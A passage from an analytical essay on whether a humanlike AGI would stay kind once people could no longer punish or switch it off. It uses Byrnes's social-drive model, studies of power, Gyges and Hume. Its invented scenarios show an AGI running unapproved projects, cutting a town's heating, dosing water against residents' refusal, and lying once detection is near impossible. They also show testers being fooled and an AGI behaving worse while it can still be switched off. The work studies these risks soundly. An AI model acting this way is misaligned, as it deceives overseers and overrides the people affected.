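Outside support is everything other than the AGI's pleasure in the technician's happiness that keeps her its friend, such as the help she gives. The share of the AGI's present liking for her that this pleasure renews is k. If k is 0.5, outside support of 0.4 holds the friend value steady at 0.8. When she can no longer help and the support drops to 0.1, the friend value falls to 0.5, then 0.35, then about 0.28, and settles near 0.2. The pleasure slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. If k were 1, the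 AGI's liking would fully renew itself and no longer need the help that started it. Much of the disagreement about whether an independent AGI would remain kind is about whether k is closer to 0.5 or to 1, and nobody has measured anything like it, even in people.

Byrnes gives one reason to think that k could be high. When we admire someone, we give that person the power to hurt us, for example by rejecting us, and this raises the stakes. An AGI fond of the technician would then still depend on her good opinion after it had stopped depending on her for electricity. But he also thinks that people want approval most from those who seem important to them. If the AGI's arousal had already fallen, her opinion would matter less to it and might not be enough to raise its arousal again. A strong attachment might keep itself going while a weak one faded, so an AGI that became fond of people long before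 it could do without them would have a better chance of staying fond of them.

There are also reasons to think k could be low. The AGI's pleasure depends on the technician being happy, so if she were usually miserable, thinking about her would usually be unpleasant. Byrnes suggests that this may push a person towards the enemy side. People may also keep their distance from someone so powerful. In van Kleef's experiment, speakers felt less connected to the listeners who felt powerful. And an AGI that had drifted away from people might not miss them. *Not so lonely at the top* reviews evidence that power makes people feel more self-sufficient and less willing to help others, but argues that this kind of distance is different from loneliness. If so, loneliness wouldn't reliably bring a powerful person, or a humanlike AGI, back to people.

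Outside support could also weaken while people were still useful to the AGI. Schmid Mast and colleagues cite research in which powerful people were less grateful for favours because they doubted the favours were genuine. An AGI that controlled a city's food supply would have good reason for the same doubt, since people would be nice to it whatever they felt. If it were better at reading people, it would only be more certain who was pretending.

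The friend value could even become negative. If people stopped being helpful and got in the way, by objecting to a reservoir or trying to switch the AGI off, thinking about them would become unpleasant. With a friend value of −0.2 and arousal of 0.5, the technician's misery would give the AGI a small reward of 0.4, or no reward if its designers had left out spite.

If Byrnes is right about people, an emulation would be the most exposed of the three possible minds, because it would have the whole human system, unadjusted by any designer. The AGI with no social drives has no sympathy to lose. For the AGI with selected drives, the argument depends on whether arousal and the friend value respond to usefulness at all. Human brains may link them because our ancestors needed to know which companions they could rely on. An engineer would have no such reason, but might copy the link without noticing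 it.

### Accurate models of people

In the table, the AGI always knows that the technician's feeling is −4. Greater intelligence would make that figure more accurate, but it wouldn't raise either of the numbers that multiply it. It would reduce the stereotyping that Fiske wanted to explain a good deal, because a stereotype is a shortcut that produces mistakes, and an AGI that could form an accurate picture of every applicant with little effort would have little use for it.

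An accurate picture of a person can serve purposes unrelated to their welfare. An AGI that ran a chain of pharmacies might know more about a widower living alone than his neighbours did, predict to the day when he would stop collecting his heart medicine, and use the prediction to avoid overstocking. Schmid Mast and colleagues similarly wonder whether powerful people remember more about others because they store the information in case it becomes useful.

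People testing such an AGI for corruption could therefore be misled if they asked it what a patient was feeling and why, because it would give excellent answers even if it had become corrupt. They would have to check whether it still helped the patient when that meant giving up something else it wanted.

The AGI might eventually become less accurate about people too, because it would have less need to be. Mistakes about the widower matter to it only while it sells him medicine. If it moved on to projects that didn't involve people, it could be wrong about him for years without losing anything. An AGI that cared about him would still want to know how he was.

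### Attention for eight billion people

The experiments provide much less evidence about overload than about need. Overbeck and Park's professors had only four correspondents, and van Kleef's listeners had only one partner at a time. The heartbeat experiment by Moeini-Jazani and colleagues shows why the two causes need separate tests. On a scale where 100 means counting every heartbeat correctly, participants in the manager role scored 65.8 on average, while equal colleagues scored 53.5 and subordinates 51.2. The researchers take this as evidence that power turns attention inward, away from other people. Overload can't explain the result, because each manager expected only one subordinate, who hadn't even arrived. But the researchers didn't measure how much attention managers paid to anyone else, so the experiment doesn't show that managers neglected people.

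Human attention is limited, so a minister responsible for a million pensioners can't know them all, however kind she is. An AGI could get around this limit by running many copies of itself at once. If each copy attended to one person at a time, about 15,000 copies working without a break could give each of the world's eight billion people a minute a year. Giving everyone an hour a day would take about 333 million copies. Faster chips would help with reading someone's medical records but wouldn't speed up a conversation, because people don't talk faster when the listener thinks quickly.

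Whether the AGI would use its copies this way depends on what else they could do. Suppose a copy can spend an hour either talking to a lonely old man, which is worth 3 units to the AGI because of its sympathy for him, or improving the design of a chip, which is worth 2. It talks to him. Then the AGI gets better at designing chips, and an hour of that work becomes worth 20. The copy now works on the chip instead, although the AGI feels as much sympathy for the man as before. Because the AGI is more capable, it gives up more by spending an hour with him, just as a surgeon gives up more in earnings by spending an hour with her children than she did when she was a student.

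Extra copies solve this problem only if the AGI runs out of better things for them to do. If useful work on chips is limited, the AGI will do the most valuable design work first, and later hours will add less. With enough copies, another hour of design might be worth only a tenth of a unit, and talking to the old man would be worth far more. Even if the AGI's sympathy had fallen to a sixteenth of its former strength, as in the technician's case, the conversation would still be worth more than the design work, at about 0.19 units. An AGI with limited ambitions and enormous resources could therefore treat people well even with very little sympathy.

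An AGI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible would always have another theorem for the next copy to work on. More computing power would give it more copies, but none of them would visit the old man unless his company was worth more to the AGI than another theorem. Abundance also wouldn't help someone for whom the AGI had no sympathy at all, because a visit would be worth nothing to the AGI, and so never more than whatever else the copy could do. In both cases, the old man needs the AGI to care more about him, and more computing power wouldn't change how much it cares.

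Even if enough copies attended to people, their sympathy would still have to influence the AGI's larger decisions. As Byrnes describes it, the sympathy circuit responds to one person's apparent feelings at a time, for a fraction of a second. It doesn't add up the feelings of everyone a decision affects. Suppose that 1,000 copies look after the residents of a valley and 9,000 copies are designing a reservoir that would flood it. Each copy that looks after the residents feels the loss as −6, and each designer values the reservoir at +1. If the AGI adds up its copies' rewards, the gain outweighs the loss by 9,000 to 6,000 because more copies are working on the reservoir. If it averages each group separately and compares the results, the loss outweighs the gain by 6 to 1. Byrnes's model is of a single brain, so it doesn't specify which method to use.

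The copies might also come to differ in how much they care about the residents. A brain-like AGI keeps learning, so copies that spent years with the residents could become fond of them, while copies that worked only on concrete and water pressure would have nothing to sustain their liking for them. The AGI as a whole would then have plenty of attention and sympathy for the residents, but the copies that decided whether to build the reservoir might have very little of either.

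## Approach motivation and seeing people as means

Even an AGI with time for everyone could treat people badly if it mainly noticed what they could do for it. An influential theory in psychology predicts that power makes people more likely to see others this way, by making them more inclined to go after what they want and less careful about what might go wrong.

### Approach and inhibition

The theory comes from *Power, Approach and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2000), a working paper whose final version appeared in 2003. It relies on a distinction between two brain systems. The approach system makes people pursue rewards. The inhibition system works like an alarm, interrupting what people are doing and making them watchful and uneasy. For example, it stops a junior employee halfway through a joke when he notices the director's expression.

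Keltner and colleagues think that social position shifts the balance between approach and inhibition. Powerful people have more rewards within reach and more freedom to take them, which activates approach. People without power face threats, punishment and restrictions, which activate inhibition.

| | More power | Less power |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rewards, and whatever in other people serves one's own goals | Threats, other people's interests, and whatever in oneself serves their goals |
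| Feeling | More positive | More negative |
| Thinking | Automatic, with snap judgements | Controlled and deliberate |
| Conduct | Uninhibited | Inhibited |

The predicted effects of power on attention are already close to corruption. A servant studies his master's wishes because he will suffer if he gets them wrong, while the master notices that the servant is strong and can cook. Fiske's explanation was that the master doesn't need to pay closer attention. According to the approach theory, abundant rewards also matter, so a master with many opportunities should behave differently from one who is merely safe.

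### What the meta-analyses support

In *The approach-inhibition theory of power*, Sabey and colleagues (2025) tested these predictions by pooling 1,712 results from 813 samples, with 269,534 participants in all. The results generally supported the theory, and power was more strongly associated with the approach outcomes than with the inhibition ones. In W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey says that power increases people's focus on rewards more than it decreases their focus on threats.

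Power could make people bolder by changing what they notice, how they think or how they feel. Sabey and colleagues compared these three routes and estimated that most of power's effect on behaviour came through feelings. People with more power felt more pride, happiness and gratitude, and people who felt that way acted more boldly. This kind of analysis can't easily rule out the reverse, that acting boldly makes people feel good.

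A separate meta-analysis, *Approach-Inhibition Theory of Power* (Wei and Jiao, 2024), pooled 261 results from 154 papers. Power had an average correlation of 0.20 with approach behaviour and −0.14 with inhibited behaviour, accounting for about 4% and 2% of the variation, respectively. Power correlated almost equally with desirable kinds of approach, such as speaking up and sharing knowledge (0.21), and undesirable kinds, such as dishonesty and aggression (0.19).

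Some of these results come from questionnaires about how powerful people feel, and bold people may feel powerful because they are bold. Feeling powerful also mattered much more than holding a powerful position, accounting for 89% of the variation in approach behaviour that the two explained together. Wei and Jiao even found signs of more inhibition in people who held power without feeling powerful. An AGI that controlled a country's electricity might therefore show none of these effects unless something in it corresponded to feeling powerful.

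Zhu and colleagues found no average effect of power on helping, which is compatible with power making people bolder, because helping can come from either approach or inhibition. Someone who jumps into a river to save a child is acting on approach, while someone who leaves the last slice of cake for a colleague is holding back. Power should encourage the first kind of helping and discourage the second, so the average could easily be near zero. Wei and Jiao counted helping and altruism as inhibited behaviour, and there the correlation with power was only −0.07, just short of statistical significance.

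Sabey compares power to caffeine, because it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". The studies he reviewed link power both to more helping and to more aggression, risk-taking and sexual harassment. These findings fit the view that power amplifies a person's existing character, but they don't establish it, because helping and aggression would also both increase if power simply made everyone more active.

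### Power as focus on the current goal

Guinote (2017), in *How Power Affects People*, agrees that power activates approach. Keltner and colleagues emphasised rewards and pleasant feelings, but Guinote thinks power strengthens the pursuit of whatever goal is active at the time, which is often the goal that comes with the job and may involve no pleasure.

Her argument distinguishes liking a reward, which means enjoying it, from wanting it, which means being ready to work for it. Neuroscientists associate wanting with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In one study she cites, monkeys had similar dopamine levels when they lived alone, but once researchers housed them in groups, those that became dominant had higher levels. Yet when the monkeys could give themselves cocaine, the subordinate ones took more of it. Dominance seemed to increase motivation without making the monkeys greedier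 for pleasure. Similarly, powerful people in one experiment preferred a larger sum of money later to a smaller one immediately.

In an experiment in *From power to action* (Galinsky et al., 2003), participants with power were more likely than others to move an annoying fan, which fits either theory. Other results that Guinote cites fit her theory better. Participants with power acted more generously than others when the task was about helping, and more selfishly when it highlighted a chance of personal gain. They also paid more attention to information about work when describing a working day, and to social information when describing a day off. People without power varied their attention less.

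Focusing on one goal has drawbacks. Guinote and a colleague asked students when they would hand in an essay due two weeks later. Those who had just made decisions that supposedly affected other students underestimated the time they needed by more than a control group did. They concentrated on finishing the essay and overlooked everything else they had to do in that time.

Guinote adds that power doesn't necessarily change how important people's goals are to them. A rule that is common in models of choice, including those for reward-learning machines, shows how behaviour can change anyway. Let H be the pull of helping someone and O the pull of the best alternative. The chance of helping is

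1 / (1 + e^(−β(H − O)))

where β is how consistently the person acts on the stronger pull. If helping is stronger by 1 and β is 1, the person helps 73% of the time. If power raises β to 3, this becomes 95%. For someone whose alternative is stronger by 1, helping falls from 27% to 5%. In a group with equal numbers of each, half of all opportunities to help lead to help both before and after, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that power did nothing.

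An AGI that always carried out its highest-scoring plan would already act on its strongest motive, however little power it had, so gaining power couldn't make it more single-minded in this sense. Guinote's effect could matter for an AGI that copied more of how the brain chooses, or for an emulation.

Many of the experiments behind her account used the same brief reminders of power that have done badly in larger replications. *The influence of social power on neural responses to emotional conflict* (Ma and Zhang, 2021) also mentions studies in which powerful participants were worse at telling objects apart or recognising emotion in voices, though on her account power should have helped them focus. Like the amplification view, her account is also easy to fit to behaviour afterwards by choosing a suitable goal.

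There is also evidence that power makes people more selfish. Five-year-olds in a high-ranking position gave fewer stickers to a child in need, even when experimenters had assigned the ranks. Guinote's explanation is that power often strengthens self-serving impulses because they are common and come to mind easily. If she is right, power's effect on an AGI would depend heavily on which motives came to mind most easily for it, and a designer couldn't assume that these would be the same as a child's.

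### Objectification

Objectification means valuing a person for their usefulness to one's goals. Gruenfeld, Inesi and colleagues (2008), in *Power and the objectification of social targets*, ran six studies on whether power encourages it. The first compared executives with business students, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *research objects of power*. The executives were more inclined to see their relationships as means to their own success, but people who think that way may also be more likely to become executives.

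The other five studies were experiments that varied how powerful participants felt and whether they had work, social or sexual goals in mind. Participants who felt powerful preferred the company of people who could advance their goals, even if those people weren't very nice. This preference was stronger than among participants with little power or those in a neutral condition. The effect depended on having an active goal, as Guinote's account predicts.

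Wanting to be with useful people is fairly mild, though. A patient who prefers a rude, brilliant surgeon to a charming, clumsy one isn't corrupt. Gruenfeld herself argues that organisations couldn't work without objectification, whether you are "building your own empire or trying to save the world". The experiments measured whom powerful people approached, not how much harm they would do to people they had no use for.

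Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, doubted that power was the cause. They found 13 earlier studies of power and objectification, none of which had compared people with little power to people in equal relationships. They ran the comparison themselves, with two samples of 900 people, and registered their plans for the second in advance. Participants described a working relationship in which they had power over a partner, the partner had power over them, or neither had power over the other. Half the participants then answered questions about objectifying that partner. The rest said how likely they were to speak first in situations such as a brainstorming meeting.

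People with little power were less inclined to speak first, as the approach theory predicts, but they objectified their partners as much as people with power did. If objectification came from a stronger approach system, people with little power should have done it less. Schaerer and colleagues suggest that unequal relationships usually exist so that each side can get something from the other. For example, a supervisor sees an analyst as someone who can finish the project, and the analyst sees the supervisor as a source of income.

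An AGI in a laboratory might likewise see the staff as a source of electricity long before it had power over anyone. In the experiments, powerful people were drawn to those who could help them, which gave useful people some protection, but nobody would have that protection once the AGI needed no help.

Schmid Mast and colleagues cite a meta-analysis with a stronger result, an average correlation of 0.29 between having power and evaluating others negatively. But people can have a low opinion of someone's work and still care about their welfare. Guinote cites more worrying evidence from experiments in which powerful participants attributed fewer distinctively human qualities to others. If thinking of people that way kept Byrnes's person-detection flag off, it would stop sympathy altogether. Nobody has tested that link, though, and it's possible to notice that someone is useful while still seeing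 them as a person.

### Approach and inhibition in a reward-learning agent

A simple formula shows how approach and inhibition could enter into an AGI's choice of plans:

score of a plan = a × gain − b × (threat + harm)

Gain is the reward the AGI expects from reaching its goal. Threat is the chance that people will retaliate multiplied by how bad the retaliation would be for the AGI. Harm is the punishment it expects to feel, through sympathy or other people's disapproval, because of what the plan does to people. The numbers a and b are its sensitivities to reward and punishment. The AGI carries out any plan with a score above zero.

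When an AGI becomes so strong that nobody can stop it or switch it off, people no longer pose a threat to it. Any competent planner would notice this and adjust its plans, even without an approach system, a good mood or a taste for power. An AGI with no social drives would do so as readily as an emulation. Its conduct might change a great deal, but its regard for people would stay the same, because it would give harm to them as much weight as before.

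A change in a or b, by contrast, would require something in the AGI that connects its power to its sensitivities. A planner has no reason to feel the same punishment less just because it has become powerful. Human brains may contain such a connection, but an ordinary reward function doesn't need one, because it can represent rewards and punishments as positive and negative numbers on a single scale. Only the ratio between a and b affects decisions, since doubling both just doubles every score.

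A fall in b would be dangerous because b applies to harm as well as threat. In Byrnes's model, a friend's suffering is a punishment. If power made the AGI less sensitive to punishment in general, the AGI would become both less afraid of people and less moved by their suffering, which would be corruption in the full sense. But Sympathy Reward also includes the pleasure of making others happy, which belongs under gain. Such an AGI could therefore become more eager to make people happy while minding less about hurting them, which might confuse observers.

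Optimism instead affects the estimates. Suppose an AGI had something like a mood, so that recent successes raised its expectations of unrelated plans. This could be a sensible shortcut, since recent success is often a reason to expect more. But a powerful AGI would succeed most of the time, and so might become confident about everything, including whether people would like the results. Intelligence should help to correct this mistake, but mainly when the AGI bears the consequences. The students who misjudged their coursework would miss their own deadlines, whereas an AGI that underestimated how many families a motorway would displace would suffer only if it found out and had sympathy for them.

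Focusing on a goal could also make an AGI overlook harm. No planner can examine every consequence of every plan, and once people can't punish the AGI, its only reason to look for consequences that would hurt them is its concern for them. An AGI with moderate sympathy might look less hard than it used to, even though it would feel as much sympathy as before for anyone it thought of.

### A clinic and a power cut

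Suppose an AGI runs the hospital and the electricity supply of a cold town. It is considering two projects that the town council has not approved. One is to open a free night clinic. The other is to cut off the heating for a night to finish a computation sooner. Each project would give the AGI a gain of 6.

While the council can take away its control, the AGI expects a 60% chance of a punishment of 10, so the threat is 6 for either project. The clinic would disturb a few neighbours, a harm of 1, while the power cut would leave the whole town freezing, a harm of 8. Sensitivity to reward is 1 throughout, and all the numbers are invented.

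| Situation | Night clinic | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| The council can punish the AGI | 6 − (6 + 1) = −1 | 6 − (6 + 8) = −8 |
| The council can't punish it, and its sensitivities are unchanged | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 8 = −2 |
| The council can't punish it, and its sensitivity to punishment halves | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 6 − 4 = 2 |

At first, the AGI carries out neither project. When the threat disappears, it opens the clinic but leaves the heating on, because it still minds the residents being cold. Losing its fear of the council makes this AGI more helpful. An AGI with no sympathy would count the harm as zero, so it would be indifferent to both projects at first and carry out both once the threat was gone.

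In the last row, the AGI with sympathy also carries out both plans. It wanted the computation finished all along, so it hasn't acquired a new goal, and it hasn't come to dislike the residents. The same reduction in inhibition that makes the clinic more attractive also allows the power cut. The AGI still prefers the clinic, so the town would be protected if the AGI could do only one of the two. But a powerful AGI can often pursue all its goals at once, so it isn't enough for kindness to be its strongest motive. Its weaker motives also have to be safe when it doesn't fear punishment and has less sympathy to hold them back.

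The AGI might also cut the power because it overlooked half of the harm, for example by forgetting the residents who have no other heating. The power cut would again score 2. Reminding this AGI of those residents would stop it, because they matter to it as much as ever, but a reminder wouldn't stop the AGI whose sensitivity had halved, since it already knew about them.

### When a kind goal overrides people

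An infection is spreading through the town, and the AGI could prevent it by adding a drug to the water. Many residents have refused the drug. The AGI expects a gain of 20 from seeing everyone healthy. The council can no longer do anything to it, but it wants the residents' approval, so it expects their fury when they find out to feel like a punishment of 24. The net score is 20 − 24 = −4, so the AGI respects the refusal. If its sensitivity to punishment halves, the score becomes 20 − 12 = 8, and the AGI medicates the whole town.

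The residents' health is this AGI's goal, so it isn't treating them as means to some other end. But once it has settled on that goal, their refusal is an obstacle. A less inhibited AGI would be better at overcoming obstacles, including this one. A better drug could have the same result. If the expected gain rose from 20 to 30, the AGI would override the residents even if its sensitivities stayed the same.

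A shift from inhibition to approach particularly weakens concern for other people's wishes, because that concern often works by holding someone back. For example, a doctor who considers treating a patient against his will imagines how he would react, and stops. Her desire to cure him, however, pushes her to act. If power strengthens that desire and weakens her inhibition, she may try harder to cure her patients but listen to them less.

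An AGI could also actively pursue respect for people's wishes. With Approval Reward, it might be proud of always asking first. Getting the residents' consent would then be part of its goal, and a stronger approach system would make it try harder to persuade them. If persuasion failed, it would still have to choose between their health and their refusal. If it chose their health, it might never regret it, since the residents would be well and most might eventually be glad.

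## Good conduct when nobody can object

An AGI that has stopped fearing people might still behave well because it would be ashamed not to. But shame may depend on people as much as fear does, since they can't think worse of anyone for something they don't know about. People have had the same doubt about human beings for more than two thousand years.

### Gyges and Hume's weak creatures

In Plato's *The Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd with a ring that can make him invisible. Gyges seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would both take whatever they liked if they had such rings, and concludes that people are just only because they can't get away with injustice. Plato has Glaucon make this case so that Socrates can answer it, and Socrates argues at length that injustice harms the unjust man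 himself, even if nobody finds out.

The ring doesn't necessarily corrupt Gyges. If he had always wanted the kingdom and was only afraid to take it, the ring revealed a motive he already had. The ring also only hides him, so a guard who bumped into him could still kill him. David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), considered the opposite case, in which the weak can see what the strong are doing but can't do anything about it.

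Hume used "justice" to mean mainly the rules about property and promises. He thought these rules exist only because they are useful. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, nobody would bother with property. If everyone cared about their neighbours as much as themselves, nobody would need contracts. And after a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owns it. The rules are useful only between these extremes, where goods are limited and people are moderately selfish.

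They also require the parties to be roughly equal. Hume imagined creatures living among us that could reason but were so weak, in body and mind, that they could never resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He concluded that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that we wouldn't owe them justice. They couldn't own property, because they would have to hand over anything we wanted. Only our kindness would protect them.

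A superintelligence could put people in that position. Suppose it wants a valley that a village has farmed for centuries. Treating the villagers gently may mean building them better houses elsewhere and making sure that nobody suffers in the move, but treating them justly requires asking them first and accepting a refusal. Sympathy Reward could make an AGI gentle, because that reward depends on how the villagers seem to feel, but it wouldn't make the AGI regard the valley as belonging to them.

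Hume's own examples suggest that the weak can't rely on gentleness either. He wrote that Europeans were so much stronger than the native peoples they encountered that they imagined themselves in this position, and they abandoned humanity as well as justice. He was more hopeful about women. Men in every country were strong enough to keep women in subjection if they acted together, but women could usually win some of them over. People might similarly find allies if there were several AGIs that differed in how much they liked human company, but not if there were only one.

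Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, replies that children don't make the laws, yet the laws give them rights. The strong can therefore extend their rules to those too weak to help write them. She thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak can't depend on the strong to do this. They remain at the mercy of their superiors and may resent it, but they can't change it.

Baier's reply shows that people could have rights against a superintelligence, but not that it would respect them. Children are also in a better position than people would be with a superintelligence. They have adults to speak for them, and they grow up, so a parent who mistreats them may one day have to face them as equals.

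Another way to resist Hume's conclusion is to separate the reason people first adopted a rule from the reason they keep it. Hume did this in his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, where he said that people established justice out of self-interest but approve of it out of sympathy with the public interest. Someone who has come to admire fairness may be fair even to people who could never make him regret being unfair. Whether a humanlike AGI would do the same depends on how it comes to admire things.

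### Approval Reward

Byrnes's answer for humans is Approval Reward, the form Sympathy Reward takes when the other person is thinking about you. An AGI with this drive would find it rewarding when a technician was pleased with it and punishing when she was annoyed with it. As with sympathy, the drive's strength depends on friendship and the stakes. Byrnes uses this to explain why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

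The drive makes people want approval, which can lead them to help their friends and follow the norms of those they admire. It can also lead them to flatter others, take credit they don't deserve and pretend not to have noticed a problem.

It also leads to pride, because just imagining an admired friend's reaction is slightly rewarding. Byrnes suspects that many people think about how they look to others thousands of times a day, mostly without realising it. Thinking about oneself usually involves some idea of how one appears to others, so these small rewards gradually shape the sort of person one wants to be.

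A young nurse might admire an older colleague for never lying to patients. At first, she enjoys the colleague's approval when she gives a patient bad news honestly. Years later, long after the colleague has retired, she thinks of herself as a nurse who tells the truth, and lying would make her uncomfortable. A wish for approval would be satisfied if patients and colleagues believed she was honest, but her pride requires her to believe it herself.

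Someone can have this kind of pride without caring much about others. The nurse may tell a patient the truth because she would hate to be a liar, even if she cares little about him. But a patient who can't check what she says is still safer with her than with someone who only wants to seem honest.

### Byrnes's debate with himself

Byrnes went back and forth for a long time over whether motives like the nurse's would survive an extreme imbalance of power. The argument between his pessimist and his optimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* is mostly about this question.

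The pessimist starts with Byrnes, who thinks he is more scrupulously honest than average. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and how ashamed he would be. This comes to mind because discovery is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies whose discovery was practically inconceivable, so it wouldn't imagine being caught, and shame wouldn't restrain it. The pessimist concludes that Approval Reward can make people with similar amounts of power cooperate, because any of them might catch and shame the others, but can't make a superintelligence cooperate with people who will never catch it.

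The optimist answers that people can take pride in meeting the standards of someone who isn't watching. They may want to act in ways that Jesus, or even a favourite cartoon character, would approve of. Nobody can brainwash a character who doesn't exist, so this motive gives an AGI no reason to manipulate its judge. The pessimist points to people who write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them, and the optimist dismisses this as very rare.

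Imagined judges can't object when someone misrepresents them. People have started wars believing that Jesus approved. An AGI could likewise imagine its judge as a little more lenient each time it wanted something.

The optimist also thinks the pessimist has misdescribed Byrnes's honesty. Byrnes dreads being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, it hardly bothers him to disagree with people in public, though he knows they will be annoyed and think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, he would mind the disagreement more than the lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing at that, even in private.

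Byrnes is relying on his own introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most. He may also be imagining the approval of other people who admire frankness. One of his readers can't think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who works mainly for the approval of fictional or historical characters, and believes people in those fields want approval from the living. Byrnes's observations are still useful because they distinguish pride from a wish to please whoever is listening, but they don't show that pride would last if nobody real ever shared his standards.

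Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can withstand an extreme imbalance of power, but that they arise only with a particular kind of setup. Rewarding an AGI whenever people approve of it could teach it only to seem honest. He also warns against mistaking caution for niceness, since a ruthless AGI could also be terrified of discovery.

### A lie that nobody could detect

The disagreement is easier to see in a simple formula for whether an AGI will tell a lie:

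net gain from lying = gain − (chance of detection × shame) − cost to self-image

The AGI lies if the result is above zero. In this invented example, it would gain 5 from the lie and lose 50 from shame if it were discovered. The table compares three AGIs that differ only in how much it hurts them to think of themselves as liars.

| Chance of detection | No cost to self-image | Cost of 3 | Cost of 6 |
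|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −5 | −8 | −11 |
| 8% | 1 | −2 | −5 |
| 1% | 4.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 0% | 5 | 2 | −1 |

At a 20% chance of detection, all three AGIs tell the truth, and their designers couldn't tell them apart by watching them. The first starts lying when the chance falls below 10%, and the second when it falls below 4%. The third never tells this lie, because the damage to its self-image outweighs the gain even when detection is impossible.

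Making the AGIs more easily ashamed would help very little. If the shame of discovery counted for 100 instead of 50, the first AGI would behave well until the chance of detection fell below 5%, but a superintelligence would soon reduce it further. As that chance approaches zero, so does the expected shame, however strong the shame of discovery would be, and the choice depends only on the gain and the harm to self-image.

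The first AGI has the same values when it starts lying as it had in the laboratory, so it hasn't become corrupt. It would have told the same lie in the laboratory if it had been equally sure of getting away with it. Glaucon would say that most people are like this AGI. Byrnes's optimist can be right only if at least some people are like the third AGI.

An AGI that is too proud to lie for a small gain may still lie for a large one, though. If a lie were worth 20, even the third AGI would tell it, for a net gain of 14. The damage to its self-image might grow too, because people usually find a great betrayal more shameful than a fib. But this isn't reliable when the lie seems to serve a noble purpose. An AGI that prevented a war by deceiving both governments might be proud of it.

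### Power and accountability in experiments

*Leader power and self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2012) reports three studies that varied whether leaders had to answer for what they did. Powerful leaders who were accountable acted less selfishly than those who weren't. Accountability made less difference to leaders with little power.

Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, also ran three studies of financial investment under moral hazard, where one person makes a risky decision and others bear much of the loss if it goes wrong. Power made people more likely to choose what suited themselves, unless they had to answer for how they reached their decisions, which Pitesa and Thau distinguish from having to answer only for the outcome. The journalist David Berreby concludes more broadly that officials we judge by how many terrorist attacks they prevent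 will serve themselves more than officials we judge by whether they followed the constitution.

Both papers support the pessimist, since they suggest that the people with the most power most need someone to answer to. They also suggest that a very capable AGI would be hard to supervise. A hospital could ask the AGI to explain how it chose each patient's treatment, instead of just checking how many patients recovered. But this helps only while the staff can tell a true explanation from an invented one.

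The findings deserve some caution because they predate large replications that cast doubt on similar research on power. They also concern conduct, and leaders who take less because they expect to be questioned haven't necessarily come to care more about other people.

Accountability might work in a different way, by reminding leaders that other people have interests. Diana Rus's doctoral thesis, *The Dark Side of Leadership* (2009), has evidence for something similar. In one experiment, 101 Dutch business students each believed they were leading a team of four and would divide the points it earned, although the other three members didn't exist. Some leaders could fire, reprimand and reward their subordinates, while others could only give them feedback. For some of the leaders, the rules also gave subordinates a say. Powerful leaders considered their subordinates' point of view more, and kept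 less for themselves, when subordinates had a say. In two further studies, giving subordinates a say made less difference if powerful leaders were already taking their subordinates' perspective, either because the researchers had prompted them to or because they tended to anyway.

If giving subordinates a say improves a leader's conduct mainly by reminding the leader what they want, an AGI might treat people well without fearing them, as long as something reminded it of their wishes. But subordinates with a say can also complain, and leaders may treat them well just to avoid complaints. An experiment could separate these explanations by telling leaders what their subordinates want while guaranteeing that the subordinates will never learn what the leaders decide.

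Other research by the same group is more favourable to the optimist. *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2010) reports two experiments and a survey of leaders in organisations. Powerful leaders relied more than others on their own beliefs about what a good leader does. They took less for themselves if they thought leaders should serve the group, and more if they thought leaders deserve privileges. Inner standards can evidently guide people with power, at least in a laboratory or an office, but they lead to good conduct only if the standards themselves are good.

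People can also change their standards to suit their conduct. *Notes on the Psychology of Power* cites an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval (2012), who asked people what would be fair in three games involving money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result, much like Hume's weak creatures. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse, in which case neither gets anything. A week later, the same people played the games for real money and answered the questions about fairness again. Their views of fairness had shifted to fit the game, the role they had played and the choices they had made.

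This is a problem for the third AGI in the table. It gives up a gain of 5 because lying would also bring a loss of 6, but it could take the gain and keep its pride if it persuaded itself that the statement wasn't a lie. According to Byrnes, thoughts that bring relief are rewarding, so the AGI would have a motive to find such an excuse. Greater intelligence might make it better at seeing through excuses or at inventing them. Tobore cites research in which powerful people held others to stricter moral standards than themselves, which suggests that power doesn't make people better at seeing through their own excuses.

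Rulers can also behave worse because others are able to object. Wisse, Rus and colleagues proposed in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it* that leaders who fear losing their position will grab its benefits while they can, especially where rivalry is strong. A superintelligence that nobody could remove wouldn't have this reason to behave badly, but a powerful AGI that people could still switch off might. The period before an AGI became secure in its position could therefore be worse than the period after.

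### Lee Kuan Yew

Participants in laboratory studies hold power for an hour or so, but the optimist's example, Lee Kuan Yew, was prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. His party held every seat in parliament from 1968 until 1981, when an opposition candidate won a by-election. Lee nevertheless lived plainly and was strict about corruption, even among his own ministers. This is some evidence that holding power for a long time doesn't make every ruler greedy.

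Byrnes describes Lee as sane and humble, but to judge how much Lee cared about people who couldn't object, we would have to look at how he treated those at his mercy. In 1966 his government arrested Chia Thye Poh, an opposition politician, and held him for more than 22 years without trial. Lee's defenders say he faced a real danger of communist subversion, while his critics say he used the danger to get rid of rivals.

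The detention doesn't show that power corrupted Lee either. Singapore had already arrested more than a hundred opposition politicians and activists in 1963, less than four years after he took office. His harshness towards opponents may have come from convictions he held from the start. To show corruption, we would need evidence that he cared less about his opponents in 1990 than he had in 1959.

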